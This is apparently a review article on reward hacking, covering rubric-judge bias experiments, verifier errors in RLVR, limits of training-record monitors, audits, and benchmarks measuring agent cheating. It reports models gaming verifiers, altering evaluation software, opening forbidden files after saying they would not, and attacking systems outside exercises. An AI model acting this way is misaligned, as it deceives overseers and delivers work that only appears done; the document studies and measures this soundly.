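The new check on the top scores predicted these failures about as well as an ordinary measure of how often the reward model ranked a correct answer above a wrong one. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) instead adjusts the selection rule for each prompt. The rule strongly favors the top-scoring answer when high scores are rare, and favors it less when many answers score near the maximum.

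### Rubrics scored by a language model

Developers increasingly use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks that have no automatic verifier, such as medical advice. In ordinary training, though, nobody knows exactly which flaws the model fails to detect when it grades answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias. One judge gave each answer a clean score based on the rubric. A second judge added 0.5 points if the answer contained a particular irrelevant feature, such as a sentence praising the answer. The small model in training received only the total. On a scale from 0 to 1, two human checkers gave scores within 0.095 of the clean score on average.

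The team tried four biases on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions. In six of the eight runs, the total score kept rising while the clean score stalled or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bonus, probably because the rewarded feature was too rare in that kind of answer.

The hacking hurt performance. On a separate test of following instructions, the model rewarded for self-praise scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 for the original model and 33.3 for one trained on clean scores. On health questions, the scores were 36.1, 42.8 and 47.4, respectively. However, the self-praising model from the instruction task did slightly better than the original on Arena-Hard, a general test judged by another language model. The researchers suspect that this judge also rewarded the same features, so a second AI judge may not be an independent check.

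### Finding when the shortcut began

Wang and colleagues defined the onset of hacking as the first step where two measures both pass a threshold. The measures are the average gap between the total and the clean score, and the share of top-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. For example, the thresholds could be a gap of 0.10 and a share of 20%. The team tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most common result as the onset. The table also gives the full range.

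| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (range), in training steps | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| Health | Friendly tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |

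The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means it was more common in good answers. The model found shortcuts with a ratio above 1 sooner, probably because training was already reinforcing them along with good work. There were only six runs, but the order is the same in both tasks.

To check whether people could recognise the shortcuts, five of the researchers independently labelled 120 answers from before, around and after the onset, without knowing the training step or the score. They marked each shortcut as absent, emerging or dominant. All five agreed on 85 answers, and at least three agreed on each of the others. This agreement supports the labels, but not the exact onset step.

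Outside such an experiment there is no clean score, so the team built an auditing agent that saw only the prompts, rubrics, answers, training steps and total scores. In its successful searches, the agent first sampled answers from across the whole run and looked for a habit that had become more common. It then measured how common the habit was at several checkpoints and searched more closely between the two where it rose sharply. In one health run, it found answers ending with an invitation to "feel free" to ask more, and traced the rise of that phrase to step 91, which matched the reference onset exactly.

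Wang and colleagues recommend the same procedure to human auditors. A convincing report should show that the habit was rare before the onset, rose during a definite period and continued to earn high scores afterwards. In one early trial, a language model that compared only the first and last checkpoints recognised the hacking but dated its onset to step 631 instead of 116.

The best version of the agent detected all six cases, and its timing was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the gradual change in the format run. Simpler monitors, which read a few answers at fixed intervals, missed three of the six. When they also had the total score, they missed the same three and dated the others less accurately. The shortcuts in these runs were visible in the wording, and the researchers warn that subtler ones may require outside evaluation or closer human review.

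## The digit test: 99% accepted and 2% correct

For tasks with a definite answer, developers can replace the judge with a verifier, which checks answers automatically. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) typically gives 1 point to an answer that passes and 0 to one that fails. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) examines what happens when the verifier accepts some wrong answers.

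A small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, had to apply a rule for replacing digits to a string of six digits, all 1s and 2s. If the rule turns 1 into 12 and 2 into 21, for example, the string 122112 becomes 12 21 21 12 12 21. An answer was correct only if all twelve digits were right, but the verifier checked only the last two. Of the 4,096 possible twelve-digit answers made of 1s and 2s, it would accept 1,024, and only one of those is correct.

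Each prompt also contained a misleading hint, which was a twelve-digit answer with the right last two digits and at least one wrong digit before them. A model could pass by copying the hint without applying the rule.

Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on example answers. In the last stage of this training, 30% of the examples were correct solutions, 30% copied the hint, and 40% had a wrong last digit, which the verifier would reject. The resulting model passed the verifier on 69.5% of test attempts and was correct on 30.5%.

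Reinforcement learning then ran for 20 rounds, each with two prompts and eight answers to each prompt. The algorithm, GRPO, makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average for its prompt. After training, 99.4% of the model's test attempts were accepted and 2.2% were correct, averaged over five training runs. When the starting mixture was 40% correct solutions, 40% copied hints and 20% rejected answers, 98.8% were accepted and 0.5% were correct.

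If all eight answers to a prompt pass, none scores above the average, so the model learns nothing from that prompt under GRPO. Training therefore does not move a model that always copies the hint back towards the right answer.

The researchers planted the hint and taught the model to copy it, so these figures do not estimate how often real verifiers fail.

### Acceptance and the hacked share

Moya and colleagues describe the model's answers with two numbers. Acceptance, p, is the probability that an answer passes the verifier, which is also the average reward. The hacked share, q, is the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, then

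correctness = p(1 − q)

In an invented example, the acceptance rate p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 during training, while the hacked share of accepted answers, q, rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Correctness, p(1 − q), falls from 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The rise in p alone would have added 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, but the rise in q takes away 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so the net change is −0.08.

The same comparison at a single moment gives the general condition. Correctness is falling when

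p × (growth rate of q) > (1 − q) × (growth rate of p)

The hacked share can therefore grow while correctness improves, if acceptance rises fast enough. In the example, correctness would have stayed at 0.40 if q had reached only 0.5. The reward graph would show the same rise from 0.5 to 0.8 either way.

### Two forces behind the hacked share

Correct answers and hacks earn the same reward, but training can still favour one over the other. The same network produces all the answers, so an adjustment that makes one kind more likely also changes how likely the others are.

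Moya and colleagues sort answers into correct ones (G), hacks (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its probability, which is the direction of adjustment that raises that logarithm fastest. Under idealised training that follows the exact gradient of the reward, the hacked share grows if and only if

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term is called correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive when adjustments that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. In the digit test, for example, learning to get the last two digits right might also make the model more likely to read them from the hint. Leakage can also be negative, in which case it counteracts hacking.

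The second term is hack bias. When hacks make up more of the accepted answers, more of the reward signal comes from them. Hack bias is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself, although changes in the gradients during training may stop this.

The researchers tested this in a small simulation with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. The acceptance rate always started at two thirds. The table gives the two forces at the start of training.

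| Hacked share at start | Leakage | Hack bias | Sum | What happened to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Rose |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | Rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Fell |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | Rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | −1.8 | Rose |

Acceptance rose in all five cases. In the first and last, the system really did improve as its reward rose, even though the verifier accepted some wrong answers from the start. An imperfect verifier can therefore still be useful, but an engineer can't tell from the acceptance graph which row of the table applies.

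### Two worlds with the same training record

Besides the reward graph, a training run produces prompts, answers, verdicts, and the network's parameters and gradients. Moya and colleagues prove that even a record of all of these is not enough, in general, to determine whether any accepted answer is wrong.

The proof compares two possible worlds with the same prompts, verifier and starting network. In the digit test, the user could need all twelve digits in the first world and only the last two in the second. Every accepted answer is then correct in the second world.

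If training in each world uses the same random numbers, the model gives the same answer to the same first prompt. The verifier checks only the last two digits, so it returns the same result, and the algorithm makes the same update. The second step therefore starts from the same network, and by induction the two records are identical however long training lasts.

A monitor that uses only the record must make the same decision in both worlds, so it either misses a needed alarm in the first or raises a false one in the second. A monitor that makes some random choices has the same probability of raising an alarm in both, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, and an alarm has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

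Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not solve the problem. In any world with both correct answers and hacks, swapping the two groups gives a second world with the same record, but where every accepted answer that was right is now wrong, and vice versa. However a monitor labels a particular answer, the label has at least a 50% chance of being wrong in one of the two worlds.

The swap also limits attempts to correct the training, because an update that makes hacks less likely in one world makes correct answers less likely in the other. A method that relies only on the record therefore cannot guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers.

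The KL penalty also has this limit, because it discourages good and bad changes alike. The penalty can still be useful if the starting policy rarely hacked. Moya and colleagues show that the probability of a hack can change by at most √(KL/2), so a KL divergence of 0.02 allows a rise of at most 10 percentage points.

### What the proof assumes

The argument assumes that the verifier, the distribution of prompts and the meaning of "correct" stay fixed, and that the record contains no information about correctness beyond the verdicts. It does not depend on the idealised training used to derive the two forces. It also holds if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, because both worlds are still possible and the monitor still cannot tell them apart.

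The prompt asks for every digit to be replaced, so anyone who reads it can see that a copied hint is wrong and could dismiss the second world as absurd. Moya and colleagues accept that knowledge of the task can rule out such worlds, and they do not claim that every monitor fails on every task. Their theorem shows that no guarantee can cover every meaning of "correct" compatible with the verifier.

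The auditing agent in the rubric experiments could find shortcuts without seeing the clean score because it used knowledge from outside the training record about what a good answer looks like. A monitor's success therefore depends on the quality of that knowledge.

### How audits break the tie

Auditing whether an accepted answer is correct rules out every world in which the opposite is true. One audit is enough to tell apart the two worlds in the digit test if the audited answer is a copied hint.

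Moya and colleagues also used audits to correct the training, a method they call projected audit correction. They estimated from the audited hacks how to adjust the network to make hacks less likely, then removed the part of this adjustment that would change total acceptance. If acceptance stays the same while hacks become rarer, correct answers must become more common by the same amount.

When they audited a random quarter of accepted answers, they counted each hack they found four times to account for the unchecked answers. This gives the right estimate on average, though individual estimates are noisier. The table shows the results on test prompts for the first starting mixture.

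| Training | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| Verifier reward only | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| With correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| With correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Simpler correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

The run without audits ended with a reward of 99.4%, although its model was nearly always wrong. The run with a quarter of answers audited ended with almost the same reward, 99.5%, and its model was nearly always right. Auditing a quarter of the answers took an average of 72 labels per run, compared with about 293 for auditing all of them.

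The simpler correction in the last row leaves out the projection, the step that protects acceptance. It ended about as well, so the labels seem to have mattered more than the projection. But the projection sped up learning. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds averaged 85.0% with it and 65.6% without it.

For idealised training in which the audits cover every hack the model produces, Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on the hacked share at time t:

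q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) · q(0) + (D / 4λκ) · (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively the audits oppose hacking, and D is the greatest pressure towards hacks from the verifier's reward. With invented values of 2 for λκ and 0.4 for D, a hacked share of 60% falls to at most about 12% by time 1, and the upper bound then approaches 5%. This requires the correction to remain effective throughout, which is not certain as the model changes.

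The audits in the digit test were also easier than most real ones. A program supplied perfect labels, and every accepted answer had a chance of being checked. If auditors always skip a certain kind of answer, or make the same mistake as the verifier, the correction may not remove the hacks they miss.

### Rules that survive a change of names

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that models nobody had deliberately taught to cheat gave wrong answers that were accepted. They described several trains to each model, said which went east and which went west, and asked for a rule that explained the difference. A good answer might be "a train goes east if it has a red car".

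A simple verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for each train. A model can pass this check without finding a rule by listing the eastbound trains by name. Some models did this openly, while others wrote the list as a rule, such as that a train goes east if it contains one of several named cars.

To detect the lists, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars but kept their colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works after the change, whereas a list of the old names fails. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed the check with the original names but failed it with the new ones.

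The table shows results for three OpenAI models from 2025 on the 250 hardest of the 1,000 tasks. The simple verifier's score is the sum of the first two percentage columns.

| Model | Passed both checks | Passed only the original check | Accepted by the simple verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | about 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 23.6% | about 68% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 73.6% | about 77% |

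The simple verifier would rank the three models in the reverse of their true order. But on the easiest 250 tasks, none of the three took a shortcut and each solved at least 99% of them, so the simple verifier's scores were accurate there. More effort also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high.

Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in the models they classed as trained without RLVR, though they had to presume which training methods OpenAI used for its models. Two of the three OLMo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts. The third, OLMo-3.1, took 13 and had longer RLVR training than its predecessor.

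A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one with the simple verifier as the reward and one with the renaming check. In the first copy, the scores on the two checks rose together until about step 250. The simple score then kept climbing while the renaming score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the copy trained with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero.

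The renaming check works because it adds the fact that names don't matter to the task, so a list of names can't count as a correct answer. But the check would still accept a "rule" that picks out each eastbound train by an exact description of its cars, because renaming doesn't change those descriptions.

Developers can also test the verifier before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing it, which means feeding it many generated answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. In the digit test, changing any of the first ten digits of a correct answer would expose the fault immediately. A second model can also judge whether each answer follows the instructions, but *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) points out that running it throughout training takes extra memory and computing time.

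### Four confirmed hacks in 4,352 attempts

Errors are harder to count when a task takes dozens of steps. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes an audit of Occamy-1.0, a model for long office tasks that involve files, software tools and online services.

In the audit, programs first searched the trajectories for suspicious signs, such as tampering with the grader or a high reward for very little work. Reviewers then assessed each trajectory in the context of its task, and any that seemed to involve hacking received a second, independent review. Finally, the team checked the most serious cases against the raw tool-use records and grader evidence. It confirmed a hack only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation.

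In its latest audit of 4,352 trajectories, the Accio Team confirmed four hacks, all in repeated attempts at the same task. That is about 0.09% of trajectories, but it is not an estimate of the hacked share, q, because the team did not count ordinary mistakes or incomplete work as hacking. Moya and colleagues count every wrong answer that the verifier accepts.

The strict rule for confirming a case makes the four hacks credible but may exclude others. The best estimate of the true number is eight if the audit catches half of all hacks, and 40 if it catches one in ten, which is still under 1% of trajectories. The team could measure the catch rate by planting known hacks among the trajectories and counting how many the audit finds.

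Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent, because they share any loophole in it. If all 4,352 trajectories were independent, four cases would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.24%, at the 95% confidence level. But if the sample consisted of 16 attempts at each of 272 tasks, one exploitable task would be compatible with up to about 2% of similar tasks having a loophole that the model would find and the audit would catch.

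The team concludes that the hacking came mainly from faulty tasks and graders, not from strategic deception by the model. The concentration of cases on one task supports the claim about faulty tasks and graders, since repairing that task might prevent all four. It is weaker evidence against deception, because a model that hid its actions well would be less likely to be counted.

During development, the team found other faults in tasks that can encourage hacking. Some tasks required the model to understand images but gave it no working tool for doing so, and the grader rewarded plausible made-up answers. In other cases, agents found the reference answers in public repositories. Selecting tasks by success rate can make this worse. An impossible task may seem suitable for training if the model sometimes passes by reading a database directly instead of using the intended tool, and training then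 reinforces the trick.

The team also found that reward can fail to reflect improvement. In one run, the reward stayed flat for a long time while the model's use of several tools at once varied considerably. The reward began to rise only after this behaviour became more stable. The team therefore tracks tool use and trajectory length alongside the reward, and inspects a run when behaviour changes but the reward does not.

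### When acceptance is almost correctness

Mathematical proof is the most favourable case for a verifier. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs detailed enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. If the kernel works properly, it accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows from the axioms. The hacked share, measured against the formal statement, is then practically zero.

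A proof from November 2026 shows how far such checking can go. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

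Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof that could not run any code, so malicious instructions in the original files could not interfere with them. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. This rules out the possibility that the proof assumed what it was supposed to establish.

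Those checks apply to the proof, but a valid proof can prove the wrong statement. Suppose someone wants to prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, but forgets to write "prime" in the formal version. The statement is then trivial, since 10 is 9 + 1 and 12 is 11 + 1, and Lean will correctly accept a proof of it. A reward for accepted proofs would not encourage a system to report the omission.

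Adding more checkers does not help with this kind of error. If there is a 5% chance that a hastily written statement misses the intended meaning, then even with a perfect checker, we can be at most 95% confident that the intended theorem has been proved.

The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore checked the statement separately. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the formal version of the Riemann hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described a formal statement for Mathlib the year before, so nobody had tailored it to make this proof easier. The communities put the library's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

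Most new problems do not come with a statement that experts have already examined. An audit of these problems can concentrate on whether the statement expresses the intended problem, since the statement may be only a few lines long even when the proof has millions.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true, and Lean does not check whether a proof explains that. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as presenting a complete argument before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. So a reward for accepted proofs is excellent evidence that a system can prove theorems, but much weaker evidence that it can explain them.

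## Coding benchmarks: passing tests and doing the job

Software tests are much looser verifiers than Lean's kernel. A test runs a program on a few chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, so it can miss faults that appear on other inputs. It can also reject sound work. Even so, the best-known score for coding agents (language models that read files, edit code and run commands on their own) has become the share of tasks whose tests pass.

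Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An arithmetic exam full of long, difficult sentences has poor construct validity because it partly measures reading. People treat a coding score as a measure of different abilities, such as fixing the fault a user reported, writing code that a project would accept, or doing a software engineer's job. The same score can be good evidence that a system fixes reported faults but poor evidence that it can do an engineer's job.

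### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a public report of a fault or missing feature, that the project's developers later resolved. The model gets the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. A program then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the issue is resolved. The second set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the model's change broke anything else. The problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

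Some of these tests were unfair. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of the problems, with three experts on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group, once estimated that only 5–10% of those 500 were flawed.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

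In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the issue didn't mention. One test looked for a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the issue didn't describe. One issue described a single fault, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model often failed. That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, an honest model could score at most 83.6%, so the leading score of 80.9% was already close to the limit.

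Unfair tests make scores too low, but OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the public projects' problems and solutions in training, which makes scores too high. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a new setting that the issue did not explicitly request, and the model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added it. The 31 problems make up 6.2 percentage points of the score, about as much as the leading score had risen in six months, although the model may not have solved all of them from memory.

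OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies and find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some problems or fixes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment word for word. GPT-5 had been given the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so another model checked the strongest cases for leaks.

The two faults do not simply cancel out, because remembering the solutions helps most on problems with unfair tests, where the issue leaves out information the model needs. A model that is worse at programming but had seen the solutions could therefore outscore a better one that had not. OpenAI stopped reporting the score in February 2026 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

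On the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew the earlier recommendation. Even if the leading model solved every sound task, it must have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. The tests for some broken tasks checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

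### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Maintainers are the people who decide which changes to merge into a project's code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers to review 296 changes that five models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and the changes covered 95 of its 500 problems. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests rejected good work.

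Reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged. METR treats that figure as a measure of how much reviewers' decisions vary and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Without the adjustment, the average gap was 35 points.

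Maintainers rejected some changes for quality, such as wordy code or code that ignored the project's conventions. They rejected others because the change broke something else or did not fix the issue. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any change that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so fussiness over the last details does not explain the gap.

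The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after comments. METR therefore does not conclude that the models could not write acceptable changes, and thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human changes, which would make the models look worse. But METR told reviewers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

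Acceptance rates also improved over time, but by about 10 percentage points a year less than test scores. The evidence for this difference is weak, because it shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. Rising test scores therefore reflected some real progress, but the scores themselves greatly overstated how much of the work was ready to use.

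METR found valid work among the rejected changes for only one of the 27 issues it checked. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI looked at problems that a strong model often failed, and it judged the tests rather than particular answers. A change can fail an unfair test and still be wrong for another reason.

### FrontierCode

METR's reviewers judged finished changes one by one, which is slow to repeat for every new model. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark called FrontierCode for which maintainers write down their standards in advance so that software can apply them. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task.

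Some criteria are blockers, meaning a maintainer would insist on them before merging. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share it meets of all the criteria, including readability and style.

Ordinary tests check whether the change works. Another check runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code. They must fail there, because a test that passes has not detected the fault. A language model judges style and can adapt the tests to the names an agent has chosen, which avoids failures like the one over `get_annotation`.

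Before Cognition accepts a task into FrontierCode, the task's author tries to pass it with a deliberately incomplete solution, then writes a valid but unusual one to check whether the criteria wrongly reject it. According to Cognition's own analysis, FrontierCode accepts bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on 27 October, draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blockers and requires larger changes. It also puts more weight on thoroughness. If a prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a related part of the code, the agent has to fix both.

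This resembles the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests checked for things the issue did not mention. The difference is whether a competent engineer could infer the requirement from the code. An engineer who finds one bug can reasonably look for a similar one elsewhere, but could not infer that a function must have a particular name. The benchmark's validity depends on how well the maintainers distinguish between these two kinds of requirement.

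The table shows the scores that Cognition published in October, with each model at its best effort setting.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
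| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a higher score on version 2.0, 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The eight models in the table scored within 11 points of each other on the older version, but their scores span 28 points on the new one. SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth. The two versions differ in both their tasks and their standards, so the table alone can't show which caused the change.

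A score of 45.5% means that at least 45.5% of the changes met every blocker, because a failed change gets zero and a passing one gets at most full marks. The share could be 50%, with an average mark of 91% among those changes, or 60%, with an average of about 76%. Knowing how often an agent's work is acceptable requires the pass rate, which Lu and colleagues define separately.

The blockers also reflect individual judgement. One task required a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but the change failed a blocker because a later edit to the function might affect only the first line. Another maintainer might have accepted the change. METR's reviewers rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged.

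### Measuring how often models cheat

A high score can also come from cheating. In April 2026 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, got full marks on six benchmarks for AI agents without solving any of the tasks. Models had already found some shortcuts themselves. According to *BAITBENCH* (2026), METR's Von Arx and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading models had altered evaluation software while it was running. Changing the prompt reduced this behavior only in narrow settings.

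*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents take such shortcuts. It tested nine agents on tasks in ten categories, including mathematics, writing, board games and software. Most tasks include a context in which the agent should clearly do its own work, a planted clue that leads to a chance to cheat, and a defined action that counts as cheating.

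In one task, a manager wants to assess how well the agent can design a protein. An old log file gives the location of a colleague's designs. The agent may read the log, but opening the designs is cheating. After seven rejected attempts, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at the colleague's work, then opened the designs in its next step.

An attempt to cheat counts even if it fails. The overall rate, a plain average of the ten categories, ranges from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. When the benchmark came out in September, the range was 48.2% to 81.5%, according to Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026). The lower end fell because the comparison now includes newer models.

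Gray Swan, an AI safety company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker combines 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking by agents in 25 scenarios. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports reward hacking rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Much of the difference between the two lowest rates, 0.8% and 11.2%, may come from comparing different models. CheatBench's results do not include GPT-6.2 Astra, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 47%. Three models appear in both sets of results.

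| Model | CheatBench | Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |

Opus 5.5 cheats far less than the other two models on both benchmarks, which makes that result more credible. Which of the other two cheats more depends on the benchmark.

### A cheating rate is also a score

All three models have higher rates on CheatBench. One possible reason is how easily an agent can find an opportunity:

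cheating rate = P(finds an opportunity) × P(cheats after finding one)

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent cheats in 80% of the tasks where it finds an opportunity. Its overall cheating rate is 76% if it finds opportunities in 95% of tasks but 8% if it finds them in 10%, even though it is equally likely to cheat after finding one. Phan and colleagues found that both the ability to find opportunities and the tendency to use them matter. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than recent agents did, and also cheated less often after finding one.

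The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity exercises by searching the web for answers or attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 7.8% to 14.1% for five models, each run 475 times. These rates are lower bounds, because the institute's automated monitor may have missed some cases. The rates do not show that these models are more honest than the ones in CheatBench, because the tasks and the opportunities to cheat were different.

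The measured cheating rate also depends on what counts as cheating. CheatBench often relies on common sense instead of an explicit ban, because a user can't list every dishonest shortcut. In a chess task, another researcher had told agents to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan and colleagues instead told them to show their ability against other players, and the cheating rate fell sharply. An agent told to beat the best algorithms might reasonably have thought it could use a chess program.

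The harness, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, can also change how often the model cheats. Muse Spark 1.3's average cheating rate was 41.6% with its developer's harness and 96.6% with a general one, excluding the category that did not use a harness. Adding an instruction such as "Don't cheat!" often lowered the rate but did not eliminate cheating, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work.

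Like the Atari averages, an overall cheating rate can hide large differences between tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra have similar overall rates, 46% and 47%. But in a drawing competition, Fable cheated in 90% of attempts and Astra in none, while in tedious calculations, Fable cheated in 43% of attempts and Astra in all of them. Opus 5.5 cheated 62% of the time in mathematics, which accounts for more than half of its overall rate. Without mathematics, its average would be 5.6%.

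The categories use different units. The flattery score measures how far a model's probability estimates shift towards the user's opinion. A software task counts as positive if the agent cheats in any recorded attempt. An agent with a 10% chance of cheating on each of five independent attempts would cheat at least once on about 41% of tasks.

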